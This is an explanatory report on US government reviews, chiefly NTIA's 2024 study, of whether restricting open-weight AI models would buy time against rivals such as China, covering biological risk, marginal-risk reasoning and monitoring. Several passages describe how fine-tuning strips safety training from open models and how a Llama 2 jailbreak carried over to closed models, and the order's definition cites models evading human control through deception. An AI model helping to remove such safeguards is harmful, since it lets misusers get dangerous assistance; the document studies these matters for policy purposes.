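# US government assessments of whether restricting open-weight AI models would buy time against rivals

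## What open weights are and what it means to buy time by withholding them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and gives users access only through its own service. Since 2023 the US government has considered several times whether to stop American developers from publishing the parameters of their most capable models. The case for a limit is that such a model might help someone build a weapon and cannot be recalled once it is published. One argument against a limit is that rivals, chiefly China, may soon publish comparable models themselves. If a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent model a few months later, withholding the American model has bought only those few months.

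### Open and closed models

A model's parameters, which engineers usually call weights, are numbers that determine what output the model produces from a given input, such as a typed question. A large model has billions of them. Developers set their values by training the model on a vast number of examples. Training is expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

OpenAI published the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1, but kept those of GPT-3 private, and much of the industry did the same, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Other companies kept publishing, and by 2024 Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral had all released open-weight models, though not always their best ones. People often loosely call these models "open source", but most come without the data and training process that produced them.

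Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new material, such as text in a language the developer neglected. This takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, makes this point in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the main US government study of the subject. Fine-tuning is a large part of why people want open weights, and it is also how they remove the safeguards.

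### What the developer gives up

Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training tends to be shallow. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them in place. A little more fine-tuning brings them back. O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered the data used earlier in training, so that there would be less hidden knowledge to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove than those on closed ones. The worry is about the few users who have both the skill and the motive to remove them.

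Users can bypass the safeguards on closed models too. They get forbidden answers with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through its online service. But the operator of a closed model can screen what people send to it and change the defences when an attack works. As NTIA pointed out, such measures don't work reliably once the user has the weights.

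The developer also can't see what people do with the model, because they can run it on their own machines. That privacy appeals to a hospital with confidential records, but it makes misuse much harder for the developer to catch. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated groups who were using ChatGPT for cyber operations, which it could do in part because ChatGPT is closed. NTIA also concluded from this episode that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

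Finally, a developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them. A hosting site can delete a file, but everyone who has downloaded it can pass it on. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so there was hardly a central copy to delete. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so opponents of openness are not the only people who make this point.

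When a frontier model is first released, the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. That may not stay true for long. NTIA observed that newer, smaller models can do what once required a much larger one.

A government that wants to prevent misuse of an open-weight model has to act before publication, when it knows least about how people will use it.

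### Why biological weapons led the case for limits

Proposals to prohibit the release of sufficiently powerful models circulated widely in 2023 and 2024, and the risk of biological weapons was among the main reasons for them. Proponents feared that a model could supply expertise an attacker lacked, by explaining a procedure or helping with laboratory work. Specialists also worried about biological design tools, models that help design biological sequences or organisms, because they might produce information that no textbook contains. Proponents of limits told NTIA that withholding certain models trained on biological data could keep biological weapons harder to develop.

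The argument for withholding model weights is stronger for biological threats than for most others, because the attacker in this scenario is an amateur who could not build or steal a comparable model. In cybersecurity, publishing a model also helps defenders, who can use it to find and fix the same flaws an attacker would look for. AI can help with biological defence too, but a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software patch.

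The same concern appears in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden ordered work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons". He also set a reporting threshold for biology a thousand times lower than the general one. Developers had to report a model to the government if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not settle how much published weights would add to what a determined person could already find, which is the marginal risk that NTIA later tried to assess.

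### How to count the time

If the government forbids a model's publication, it buys the time between the date the model would have come out and the date a comparable one appears from a developer outside the restriction.

In a hypothetical case, a closed American model gains a worrying capability in month 0. An American developer would release an open-weight model with the same capability in month 4, and a Chinese developer will release one in month 7. The government then has four months between the capability's first appearance and its first open-weight release, an interval NTIA calls the policymaking runway. A ban that binds only American developers would prevent the month 4 release and buy three months, because the public would still get the capability from the Chinese model in month 7.

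If the two open releases are swapped, so that the Chinese model comes out in month 4 and the American one would have followed in month 7, the runway is still four months. But the ban gains no time, because the capability has already been public for three months when the ban blocks the American release.

| Invented case | US open release without a ban | Chinese open release under a ban | Runway | Time bought |
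|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developer is first | Month 4 | Month 7 | 4 months | 3 months |
| Chinese developer is first | Month 7 | Month 4 | 4 months | None |
| US developer is first, and the Chinese one needed its weights | Month 4 | Month 10 | 4 months | 6 months |

The runway is how long officials have to decide, so a government cannot use it alone to judge whether a national ban is worth having. The value of their decision depends on who publishes first and by how much.

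The subtraction is harder in the last row of the table because it assumes that American policy can change the Chinese date, which may sometimes be true. NTIA warned that countries of concern, the US government's term for rival states such as China, could build on American open models and avoid the cost of training their own. Leading laboratories had already produced models based on the architecture and training process of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. If the Chinese developer in the example needed the American weights, and would finish in month 10 without them, the ban would buy six months.

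But a rival can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training on them. A Chinese developer that got there in month 7 by distillation would still do so under a ban on publishing weights, because the closed service has been available since month 0. To delay that developer, the government would need to control access to the closed service, which is a different policy. A ban could even bring the Chinese developer's date forward. NTIA listed as one possible drawback that investment and talent might move to more permissive countries and strengthen competitors there. If that moved the date to month 6, the ban would buy two months.

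Whether models are "comparable" also depends on the task. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical treatment of release decisions, defines a substitute by the task it has to perform. One model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. Similarly, a Chinese model that matches an American one on general tests does not necessarily match it in virology. Withholding the American model could therefore buy quite different amounts of time for different tasks.

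Commey gives each group its own waiting time under restriction. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights or distil a hosted model, while the people who defend ordinary computer systems mostly can't. Under Commey's illustrative assumptions, capable adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to everyone, a capable adversary has a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute after one year, so publication would add on average only 39 percent of the model's usefulness at that point. It would add about 50 percent for defenders and nearly all of it for an opportunist with no other way to get a substitute.

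This is a real argument for restriction, and it fits the biological case, where the worry is about amateurs. But theft and distillation end the delay for capable groups, and a foreign open release ends it for everyone, including amateurs. Withholding a model does not delay a state that already has an equivalent one. Commey finds that in that case, keeping the model closed makes sense only if the misuse and lasting harm it avoids outweigh what defenders lose.

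Defenders also have to use the time that withholding buys. Commey calculates the chance that a defender with early access will finish deploying protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the model becomes public. With the same illustrative figures and an average deployment time of about five months, the three months in the example give a chance of roughly 42 percent. Commey shows that with slower defenders and faster adversaries, even a year can give a chance of only 11 percent.

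### The 2023 order and the 2024 consultation

Executive Order 14110 created a category called "dual-use foundation models." It ordered a study of what happens when the weights of such models are widely available, but did not forbid anyone to publish weights.

The definition in section 3(k) has several parts. The model must have broad training data and "at least tens of billions of parameters". It generally learns by self-supervision, which means from the raw data itself, without human labels. It must be useful in a wide range of contexts. And it must perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

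- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition covers a model even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. This provision and the wording about easy modification make sense for open weights, because the safeguards are the part most likely to be removed. The size requirement seems weaker. NTIA used a minimum of ten billion parameters and conceded that many highly capable open-weight models were smaller and so fell outside its study.

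Section 4.6 of President Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and report with recommendations. The consultation had to cover the removal of safeguards, the benefits to innovation and safety research, and possible voluntary, regulatory or international ways to manage the risks. The section does not mention rival states. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*), but the study was already finished.

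NTIA was responsible for this work and requested public comment in February 2024 through a Federal Register notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency asked whether it was possible to estimate the time between the deployment of a closed model and the deployment of an open model with similar performance, and what would lengthen or shorten that time. It also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights after their release.

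NTIA was less direct about rivals, and none of its questions named China. It asked how state and non-state actors might use open weights to create security risks, and what could go wrong if access differed between jurisdictions. It also asked how the spread of open models might serve US national security, which countries the United States should work with, and whether particular people or entities should not have access.

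NTIA also did not ask how soon a foreign developer would match an American open release. Its timing question covers the runway, which is four months in the example, but the three months that a national ban would buy depend on when the foreign model is released. Commenters could raise the matter themselves, since NTIA had invited input on questions the notice left out. Comments were due by March 27, and NTIA received 332.

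## The NTIA report of July 2024 on biological risk

NTIA published its report on July 30, 2024. A fact sheet issued the same day (NTIA, 2024) summarized the advice, which was to watch for risks but not restrict the weights of systems already available. For biological weapons, that advice depended on a narrow definition of which risks count and on a claim that no AI model at the time helped a weapon-maker more than the internet did.

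### Which risks count

NTIA's *Background* chapter explains that the agency counted only marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other technologies. A risk had to pass three comparisons to count. Without a comparison of this kind, NTIA argued, the government might treat open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

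One way to judge the marginal risk of open weights is to compare them with closed models. If a person can get the same dangerous answer from ChatGPT as from a downloaded model, the answer is not a marginal risk of open weights. But publishing weights can also make closed models less safe, which complicates the comparison. NTIA notes that a method for jailbreaking Llama 2, or getting round its refusals, also worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude. Subtracting the closed risk from the open risk misses this harm, because the harm raises the closed risk.

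Another comparison is with everything else a person could use, including search engines and AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition. Evo, an Arc Institute model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, has about seven billion parameters, below NTIA's minimum of ten billion. On a strict reading, any danger Evo already poses is therefore part of the baseline, and, oddly, a larger model that posed the same danger would count as adding no risk. The agency said that sufficiently capable biological tools of any size belong in the discussion, but it did not change the comparison.

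The remaining comparison is with open weights that are already public, so a future model counts only for the risk it adds to them. Most commenters liked the idea of marginal risk, but some defined it more narrowly. In the passages that NTIA quotes, Meta, like Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, defines it by comparison with closed models and existing technologies, without mentioning earlier open releases.

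The comparison includes existing open models because a restriction can affect only unreleased models, and it prevents only what those would have added. Suppose an open model can already help a biology graduate through eight of the ten steps in a dangerous procedure, and a developer wants to publish another that can help with nine. Blocking the new model would deny the graduate only one step, because they still have the old one, even though the new model looks alarming when compared with a search engine. If the new model covered only the same eight steps, blocking it would make no difference to what the graduate could do.

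Each release of model weights therefore makes the next American restriction harder to justify, and a Chinese release does so as much as an American one.

A dangerous ability can also become public gradually. NTIA asks whether a future model would present "substantially greater" marginal risks than existing ones. If five models in a row each make one more step public, officials may find none of them substantially riskier than the last, even though the number of public steps has risen from five to ten.

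NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an equally unsafe open model, and that the risks of both open and closed models should be managed. This is sensible, since a second dangerous model may be cheaper to run or easier to use than the first. But a developer can ignore the caveat, and an official who applies the three comparisons will still find little marginal risk to act on. The caveat matters more for other kinds of policy. NTIA said that the comparison with earlier releases is most relevant to measures that restrict weights, so it is a much weaker objection to, for example, controls on laboratory materials.

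### Chemical and biological weapons

A later chapter of the NTIA report, *Public Safety*, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The agency wrote that open weights might increase the danger because more people can get the weights and sharing them is easy.

Access to a model's weights matters most for someone who could neither build an advanced model nor jailbreak a closed one. Such a person can use a language model for chemistry expertise and laboratory help, and with the weights they can fine-tune it on specialised data. They can also remove its safeguards. NTIA cites work by Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without reducing its performance. The agency nonetheless considered it unclear how much more such a person would learn from an open model than from a closed model or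 a search engine.

Another worry is that biological design tools may produce new information. In its comment to NTIA, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, a class that infects humans. The Center concluded that a developer's decision to leave a dangerous ability out of an open model is far from final.

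Easy distribution makes this worse because people can share a modified model along with instructions for misusing it. Some experts expected the problem to grow as models became able to handle images and other kinds of input and got better at helping with laboratory work.

NTIA weighed these concerns against the physical work of making a weapon. Knowing how to design one may not be the hardest part. Producing the pathogen, toxin or chemical agent takes expertise and laboratory equipment. It also takes materials, a motive and a willingness to break laws that already prohibit these weapons. A model that supplies only a design leaves most of these obstacles in place.

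The need for laboratory skill is a weaker safeguard when a model can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph than when it can only list ingredients, because the model then supplies some of that skill. The obstacles also differ between kinds of weapon, and the agency asked future researchers to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately.

### The claim of no uplift

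In the same chapter NTIA makes its boldest claim: "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with information on the internet. If this is true, the models of 2024 added no risk on these tasks beyond what the internet already posed, and there is no need to compare them with closed models or earlier releases. The agency thought future models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data, or made them much better at multi-step reasoning.

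The endnote to this broad claim, number 49, cites no study. NTIA uses it to give a "counterpoint", AlphaFold, which is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, and cites a company web post from May 2024. AlphaFold's value to biologists does not show that it would help anyone make a weapon, and the agency does not argue that it would. But if AlphaFold is an exception, it comes from biology, the field in which the agency feared that models might create new information, and the claim that "no current models" offer uplift is too broad by the agency's own account.

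The neighbouring notes do not fill the gap. Note 50 supports the remark about future models disclosing information, and cites a comment by EPIC, a privacy organisation, and work on privacy and on deleting models. Note 51 cites *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a January 2024 study by the research organisation RAND. RAND describes it as a red-team study, in which people play the attacker. NTIA cites it there to support the statement that earlier evaluations may not cover every open model, or every closed model whose weights a developer could publish, not as proof that models offer no uplift.

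Note 52, which supports the point about physical production, differs between the PDF and web versions of the report. In the PDF, NTIA cites a paper by Terwilliger and colleagues, who argue that AlphaFold's predictions speed up experiments on protein structure but do not replace them. That argument has little to do with whether an amateur could grow a pathogen. On the web page, NTIA cites RAND instead.

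RAND's study also appears in notes 43 and 44, which support the passages on what language models can do and on how unclear their advantage over a search engine is. It is the only experiment on planning a biological attack that NTIA cites in discussing these weapons. OpenAI ran its own experiment in early 2024, but NTIA does not cite it there. NTIA also does not give RAND's results, the number of participants or the size of any difference between groups. These details matter because, if a handful of teams do about equally well with and without a model, the model may be useless to them or the trial may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

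The Johns Hopkins Center warned NTIA that none of the "small studies in the field so far" had tested models purposely trained on relevant material such as virology papers, or looked at what happens when someone uses a language model together with a biological design tool. The Center also knew of no published evaluation of how much design tools like Evo would help with a biological weapon. NTIA quotes this warning in note 229, some twenty pages after the claim about uplift, where it supports an argument for restricting models trained on biological data.

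The warning matters especially for open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can train the model further on virology papers. A test of the version its developer released may therefore be a poor guide to what the model can do after that training.

A more careful version of the claim would have been that published tests had not shown the language models of 2024 to be more helpful than the internet. This weaker version still supports NTIA's conclusion, which was only that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. But it is much less reassuring, because hardly anyone had tested the most worrying cases. The lack of a demonstrated effect is therefore a reason to test them.

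### The example matrix

In an appendix, NTIA showed how an agency might use such tests to make a decision. The example concerns a domestic attacker and the fear that AI lets more people make a weapon, and lets them work in smaller teams that need less coordination. NTIA treated the invention of more powerful weapons by skilled scientists as a separate risk.

Evaluators could begin by red-teaming the most advanced open and closed models. Specialists would then judge how much a model helped, what equipment the work required and whether the model's output included a way to use easily available materials. From this they would determine how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help and where that person can get the materials.

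NTIA gives four possible answers to each question and lists possible measures for each of the sixteen combinations. The government could restrict specific classes of models (both open weights and access to closed models), restrict specific materials, require security controls when customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive data through an online service, or do nothing.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
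|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
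| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

NTIA gives the example of someone with a specialised master's degree who can use a language model to make a weapon with materials from a specialist supplier. If the supplier faces no legal restrictions, or only light regulation such as having to keep track of purchases, NTIA says the government should consider restricting either specific classes of models or specific materials. It recommends no action if the supplier is heavily regulated, with licences required for buyers and sellers.

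In the master's case, the government could therefore require licences for the materials and leave open weights unrestricted. This would move the case from the second row of the table to the bottom one, where no further measure is necessary. For a domestic attacker, licensing has an advantage over restricting American weights, because the attacker would need a licence whichever country's model they had downloaded. NTIA's fact sheet also gives limits on materials as an example of what the government could do about biological risk.

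Licensing is no longer enough once a model can guide people with less training. If an average person or a hobbyist can make the weapon with the model's help even though the materials are heavily regulated, the only measure NTIA lists is restricting models. NTIA does not explain why, but presumably controls on materials have already failed by then. It never suggests restricting models because of what people with doctorates could do with them, perhaps because many of these people could make the weapon without a model.

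NTIA says that its template shows how a decision might work and does not recommend particular measures or cut-offs, so the thresholds in it are not US government thresholds. NTIA wanted subject-matter experts to maintain the real cases, and an agency could decline to recommend any of the options in a given cell of the template.

Even as an illustration, the matrix doesn't account for whether equivalent weights are already public, which NTIA had treated as important earlier in the report. Suppose an open model has already made the master's case a reality. A second open model with the same ability would fall into the same cell, so restricting it would still be listed as an option, although the second model adds no marginal risk. Officials would have to compare it with earlier releases separately, and would then be left with controls on materials.

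### Evidence that arrives too late

NTIA saw a weakness in its approach. Most research on what these models can do uses models that developers have already released. This research provides a baseline but cannot measure in advance what a future model will add. The agency warned that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after the models in question, "closed or open, have been released."

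If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, the government has time to make policy before open models catch up. NTIA therefore hoped to use closed models as an early warning. Commenters disagreed about how much time this would give. Unlearn.AI, a company, put the gap at six months to a year, and the Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half. Stability AI said that an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2, but that Llama 2 had taken only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought that nobody could give a general estimate.

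Researchers have to design a study in that time, recruit participants, run it and analyse the results before officials can start to debate what to do. In its discussion of gradual release, NTIA quotes a researcher's estimate that serious work on a technology's effects on society takes "multiple weeks, months, and sometimes years." If an open model follows a closed one by eight months, it could easily be out before the government has decided. If the ability first appears in an open model, perhaps after someone has fine-tuned it, officials have no advance warning.

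The comparison with earlier releases adds to this problem. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model in March. Nobody has shown that it is dangerous, so the government waits. In September, when the weights are already public, a good study finds that the model gives amateurs substantial help with a biological weapon. Another developer proposes to publish a similar model in October. The new evidence doesn't justify stopping that release, because the second model would add little to what people already have. The government could follow its own rules throughout and never have grounds to restrict anything.

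This outcome is likely if models improve in small steps and studies take months. It is not inevitable, because a closed model may provide enough warning, or the next open model may be so much better that it clearly adds a new danger.

NTIA still had a serious argument for waiting. A ban on publishing weights would slow the collection of evidence, because many outside researchers depend on open models. It would also impose substantial burdens on everyone who builds on them, so the agency wanted significant evidence of risk first. If the models of 2024 offered no uplift, waiting did little harm at the time.

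But researchers can study weights before the public gets them. NTIA describes arrangements that give only vetted researchers access, and it recommended criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights become widely available. Testers with early access could remove the safeguards and train the model on virology papers, as an attacker might. That would test one of the cases that the Johns Hopkins Center said nobody had examined, while a restriction could still have some effect. This works only if developers cooperate or the government can compel them. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks.

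The Johns Hopkins Center considered the biological risk grave enough to suggest that the government have export controls on open-weight models ready for when such measures became relevant, though it did not ask for them in 2024. Having the controls ready would shorten the argument among officials after a warning, but the research needed to produce that warning would take just as long.

Whether waiting is reasonable therefore depends on what evidence the government is waiting for. Tests on closed models and unreleased weights can give a warning in time, but they are forecasts, and officials would have to act on them before anyone had come to harm. If officials insist on evidence from models that are already public, they can judge a release only after allowing it. An unnecessary restriction also does harm, including lost research and business that may have moved abroad, but the government can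 at least repeal it.

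## The NTIA report of July 2024 on rivals, restraint and monitoring

A foreign government can pay for its own model, whereas an amateur who wants help with a weapon depends on models that other people publish. Withholding American weights may therefore delay the government less, or not at all. NTIA discussed foreign governments in a separate chapter, *Geopolitical Considerations*, which gave arguments for and against restraint. The agency thought models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether the risks or the benefits were larger, even on the subject of a single chapter. It advised the US government to leave weights unrestricted for now and to monitor the technology.

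### How American weights could help a rival

The argument for restraint begins with the American lead. NTIA wrote that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, including countries of concern. A company in one of those countries could therefore download a better model than it could train, and could spend the savings on its products or marketing. A government that would otherwise have subsidised training could spend more on educating engineers or on other technologies.

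Rivals' engineers could also study a published model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, and pick up training techniques for their own models.

NTIA also listed military and intelligence uses, including target recognition, combat simulation, signal jamming and drone swarms. Open models suit this work because they cost little and can run on local machines where network connections are poor. Running them locally also hides the work from the American developer. And a country that gets a general model for free can spend its own budget on specialised ones, such as models for producing disinformation or helping with CBRN weapons.

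Open-weight models could undercut the chip controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them to limit the computing power certain countries have for training AI. But anyone who downloads a finished model gets the result of training already done on someone else's chips. NTIA concluded that a rival could get a similarly good model without the same investment in hardware.

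But the weights replace only the training. A user still needs chips to run the model, and NTIA conceded in an endnote that the computing power saved depends on how much the user runs it. An intelligence service that wants a model for a few hundred analysts might save nearly all the computing power it would otherwise need. A company with millions of customers would save the training but still need a great many chips. The chip-control argument is therefore stronger for small-scale military and intelligence work than for a rival's AI industry as a whole.

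NTIA called the marginal risk to military and intelligence research "unknown", along with the extent to which US open models were supporting AI development in countries of concern. Both would vary by country, since one with strong laboratories of its own gains less from a free American model.

### China in the endnotes

The chapter's main text refers to "countries of concern" and never names China. China appears by name in two of the eight endnotes (82 to 89) that support the discussion of rivals and partners.

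Endnote 84 quotes the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a security research group in Washington, which told the agency that "leading Chinese labs" had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own, "with similar levels of performance". NTIA shortened "leading Chinese labs" to "leading labs" in the main text. Endnote 86 cites a February 2024 *New York Times* article whose headline describes China's push in AI as dependent on US technology. The agency cites the article again in endnote 230, where it explains how a restriction might slow countries of concern.

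NTIA cites the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a Stanford survey of the whole field, as evidence of the American lead, but gives no page number. The chapter reports no test of a Chinese model and does not estimate how far Chinese developers trailed American ones.

The CNAS remark can also support either side. It suggests that American publication helped Chinese developers. But if those developers already had models as good as Llama by the spring of 2024, blocking another American model of that quality would hardly have delayed them. According to CNAS, they had also taken a design and a training method. A company can reveal both in a research paper, so a ban that covered only weights might not have stopped them.

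### What withholding weights would leave undone

NTIA's argument against restraint was that if other countries able to build such models, now or in future, did not restrict them too, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". This is true but incomplete, because the agency did not distinguish between a risk that returns after two months and one that returns after two years, which might be enough time to prepare defences.

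The agency feared that restrictions would push talent and investment abroad. If that happened, more of the important developers would be outside the reach of the United States and its allies, which would also have less say over who gets particular weights.

Another drawback of restriction concerns countries that are neither rivals nor leaders in AI. Building a domestic AI industry takes data centres, software, trained people and a lot of time. NTIA thought that if American open models were available, many countries would use them instead of building their own. This would spread American technology and give the United States more influence over international norms. Developing countries might then use open models from countries of concern "less, if at all". The agency named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively supported open models, and hoped that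 cooperation with such partners would help promote American models elsewhere. It also hoped the models would spread democratic values, though it admitted that nothing guaranteed this.

NTIA awkwardly counts the same behaviour as a danger in one place and a benefit in another. It worries about what a rival will do with the savings if it adopts an American model and avoids the cost of training, but it expects a partner that does the same to become attached to American technology. A rival might become dependent too, which could be useful to the United States. But that dependence would give Washington little to bargain with, since it could only withhold the next model and could not take back one the rival had already downloaded.

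The market argument holds even if rivals haven't caught up. Suppose the best Chinese open model is a year behind the best American one. A ban on publishing American weights could then keep the newer abilities from the public for up to a year. But a health ministry in a poor country that wanted a free model during that year would probably choose the Chinese one, which could still be useful for answering letters. The United States can therefore lose foreign users even when a ban buys a lot of time.

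Openness had a diplomatic drawback as well. Governments looking for a way to regulate AI tend to copy existing rules, so NTIA thought stricter jurisdictions might be better placed to set international standards. The agency also imagined a divided internet, in which countries that banned open weights had to block websites in countries that allowed them.

### What commenters claimed about rivals

OpenAI (2024), which was selling access to closed models, gave the most concrete example, describing state-linked hackers it had disrupted with Microsoft's help. Had the weights been public, it argued, the hackers would have run the models on their own hardware, out of the company's reach. This is a good argument that closed models let a company see how they are misused, but it doesn't establish that the hackers were worse off for long, since they could turn to another model. OpenAI wrote of many paths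 to safe and beneficial AI, rather than presenting closed release as the only responsible choice, and asked for more careful decisions about release as models became more powerful.

Microsoft listed the theft of an advanced model by a nation state among the risks that might remain after every reasonable precaution. Keeping the weights private therefore stops amateurs, but perhaps not a rival that can steal them.

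Withers (2024), writing for CNAS in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, argued that growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag between leading models and comparable open ones. If he was right, officials could expect more warning before open models caught up. A ban would also buy more time if the same pressures slowed Chinese developers more than American ones, but these pressures could just as easily slow Meta.

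RAND came closest to addressing how much time a national restriction gains. It advised anyone who wanted to control open models to consider which foreign actors could "re-create equally capable models". NTIA quoted this advice in endnote 89 to support a sentence about coordinating with partners, but did not address the point in its main text. The quotation in the endnote stops partway through RAND's next clause, after the words "as those operating in".

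The software company Databricks thought the largest risks were those a prohibition would create for productivity, science and competition, among other things. It wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) compared open and closed models in several areas, including US foreign policy. They wanted agencies to replace vague talk of danger with precise study of marginal risk. In its summary of the comment, *OTI Urges NTIA to Encourage the Development of a Strong Open-Source AI* (2024), the institute stressed policies that would build a strong open-source AI ecosystem in the United States.

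Meta had more at stake than most because it developed the models that CNAS said Chinese laboratories had imitated. But the passages NTIA quotes from Meta's comment are about how to define marginal risk and how hard it is to predict the lag, not about rivals.

The commenters often addressed different questions. OpenAI discussed whether a developer can see and stop a hostile user, and CNAS discussed what Chinese laboratories had learned from Llama. Of the comments quoted on rivals, only RAND's raised the possibility that a foreign developer would replace whatever the United States withheld.

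### Three options and a recommendation

NTIA compared three policies.

| Option | What the government would do | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Ban publication, control exports, license access to weights or require release in stages | Might slow countries of concern and deny dangerous models to non-state groups | Hinders research and outside scrutiny; other countries may still publish |
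| Monitor | Test models, gather evidence and prepare to act on specific risks | Allows narrower measures and keeps the benefits of openness in the meantime | Costs money, burdens companies and lets rivals keep building on US models |
| Accept or promote openness | Leave developers alone, or help them through subsidies and government purchasing | Imposes the least regulation and widens access for small firms and researchers | Leaves officials less able to understand new risks and spreads dangerous abilities more widely |

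Some commenters also objected to restrictions, arguing that publishing weights is protected speech under the First Amendment, as some courts have held of open-source software. NTIA cited an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein for the opposing view and left the legal question to others. It thought restrictions on particular classes of models would do less damage than broad restrictions.

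NTIA recommended monitoring, with no restriction "at this time" on publishing the weights of dual-use foundation models. It kept open the option of restricting "certain future classes" of weights if the government judges that the risks of making them widely available "sufficiently outweigh" the benefits.

It is unclear how far the risks would have to exceed the benefits. In a later passage about when to intervene, NTIA wrote that marginal risks should "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits, which sounds like a higher bar than the recommendation's, but it did not define either phrase. An official who thought a model slightly but definitely more harmful than useful could cite the recommendation as grounds for restricting it or the later passage as grounds for leaving it alone.

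NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and also support them, for instance through subsidies. It praised a proposed national programme that would give researchers computing power and other resources.

### How monitoring would work

NTIA divided the work into collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on the result.

The government would collect evidence by encouraging companies to have their models audited, and by requiring audits where the law allowed. It would also do its own research and fund outside research. For each risk, officials would decide in advance what to measure, what level should cause concern and how they might respond, as in the agency's example matrix for weapons. They might track how many people use a model as well as what it can do.

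NTIA called closed models a leading indicator of what open models would be able to do, and expected open models to match them "within months or years". If testers find that a closed model can break into computer networks unaided, officials should expect an open model with the same ability and start preparing for it. The agency therefore wanted audits of closed models more capable than the best open ones. It also wanted officials to compare the progress of open and closed models over time, so that they would notice when an open model was about to catch up.

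This depends on American testers having access to the most advanced closed models. The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, was planning to test leading models before and after their release. American companies might cooperate, and Congress could force them to. A Chinese company with a more capable closed model would have little reason to give American testers access, and if it later published the weights, American officials might have had no chance to test the model first.

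At the evaluation stage, officials would compare the evidence with the levels they had set. They would also need better ways to decide which models deserved attention. NTIA noted that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which was too small to meet the executive order's definition, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a number of tests. A rule based only on size would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. The agency wanted the government to hire social scientists and lawyers as well as engineers, because a model's effects depend on how people use it.

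If the evidence met the threshold, the government could forbid all public access to a model, whether through its weights or through an online service. A milder rule would keep the weights private but let people use the model online. The government could also require websites that distribute models to remove restricted ones. NTIA suggested that export-control law might authorize some of these restrictions, or that Congress could pass a new law, but it did not examine the legal basis in detail. In many cases it expected measures further from the model, such as stronger filters against fraudulent email, to work better.

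The agency added that the effectiveness of restrictions on weights "depends in significant part on international alignment" about their scope and nature, because the effects of AI do not stop at borders. It recommended working with other countries and often wrote of "like-minded partners". Agreement among partners would have prevented some foreign releases, for instance by Mistral if France had joined, but it would not have bound China. If a Chinese developer can publish an equivalent model, a restriction shared by every American ally buys time only until that developer does so.

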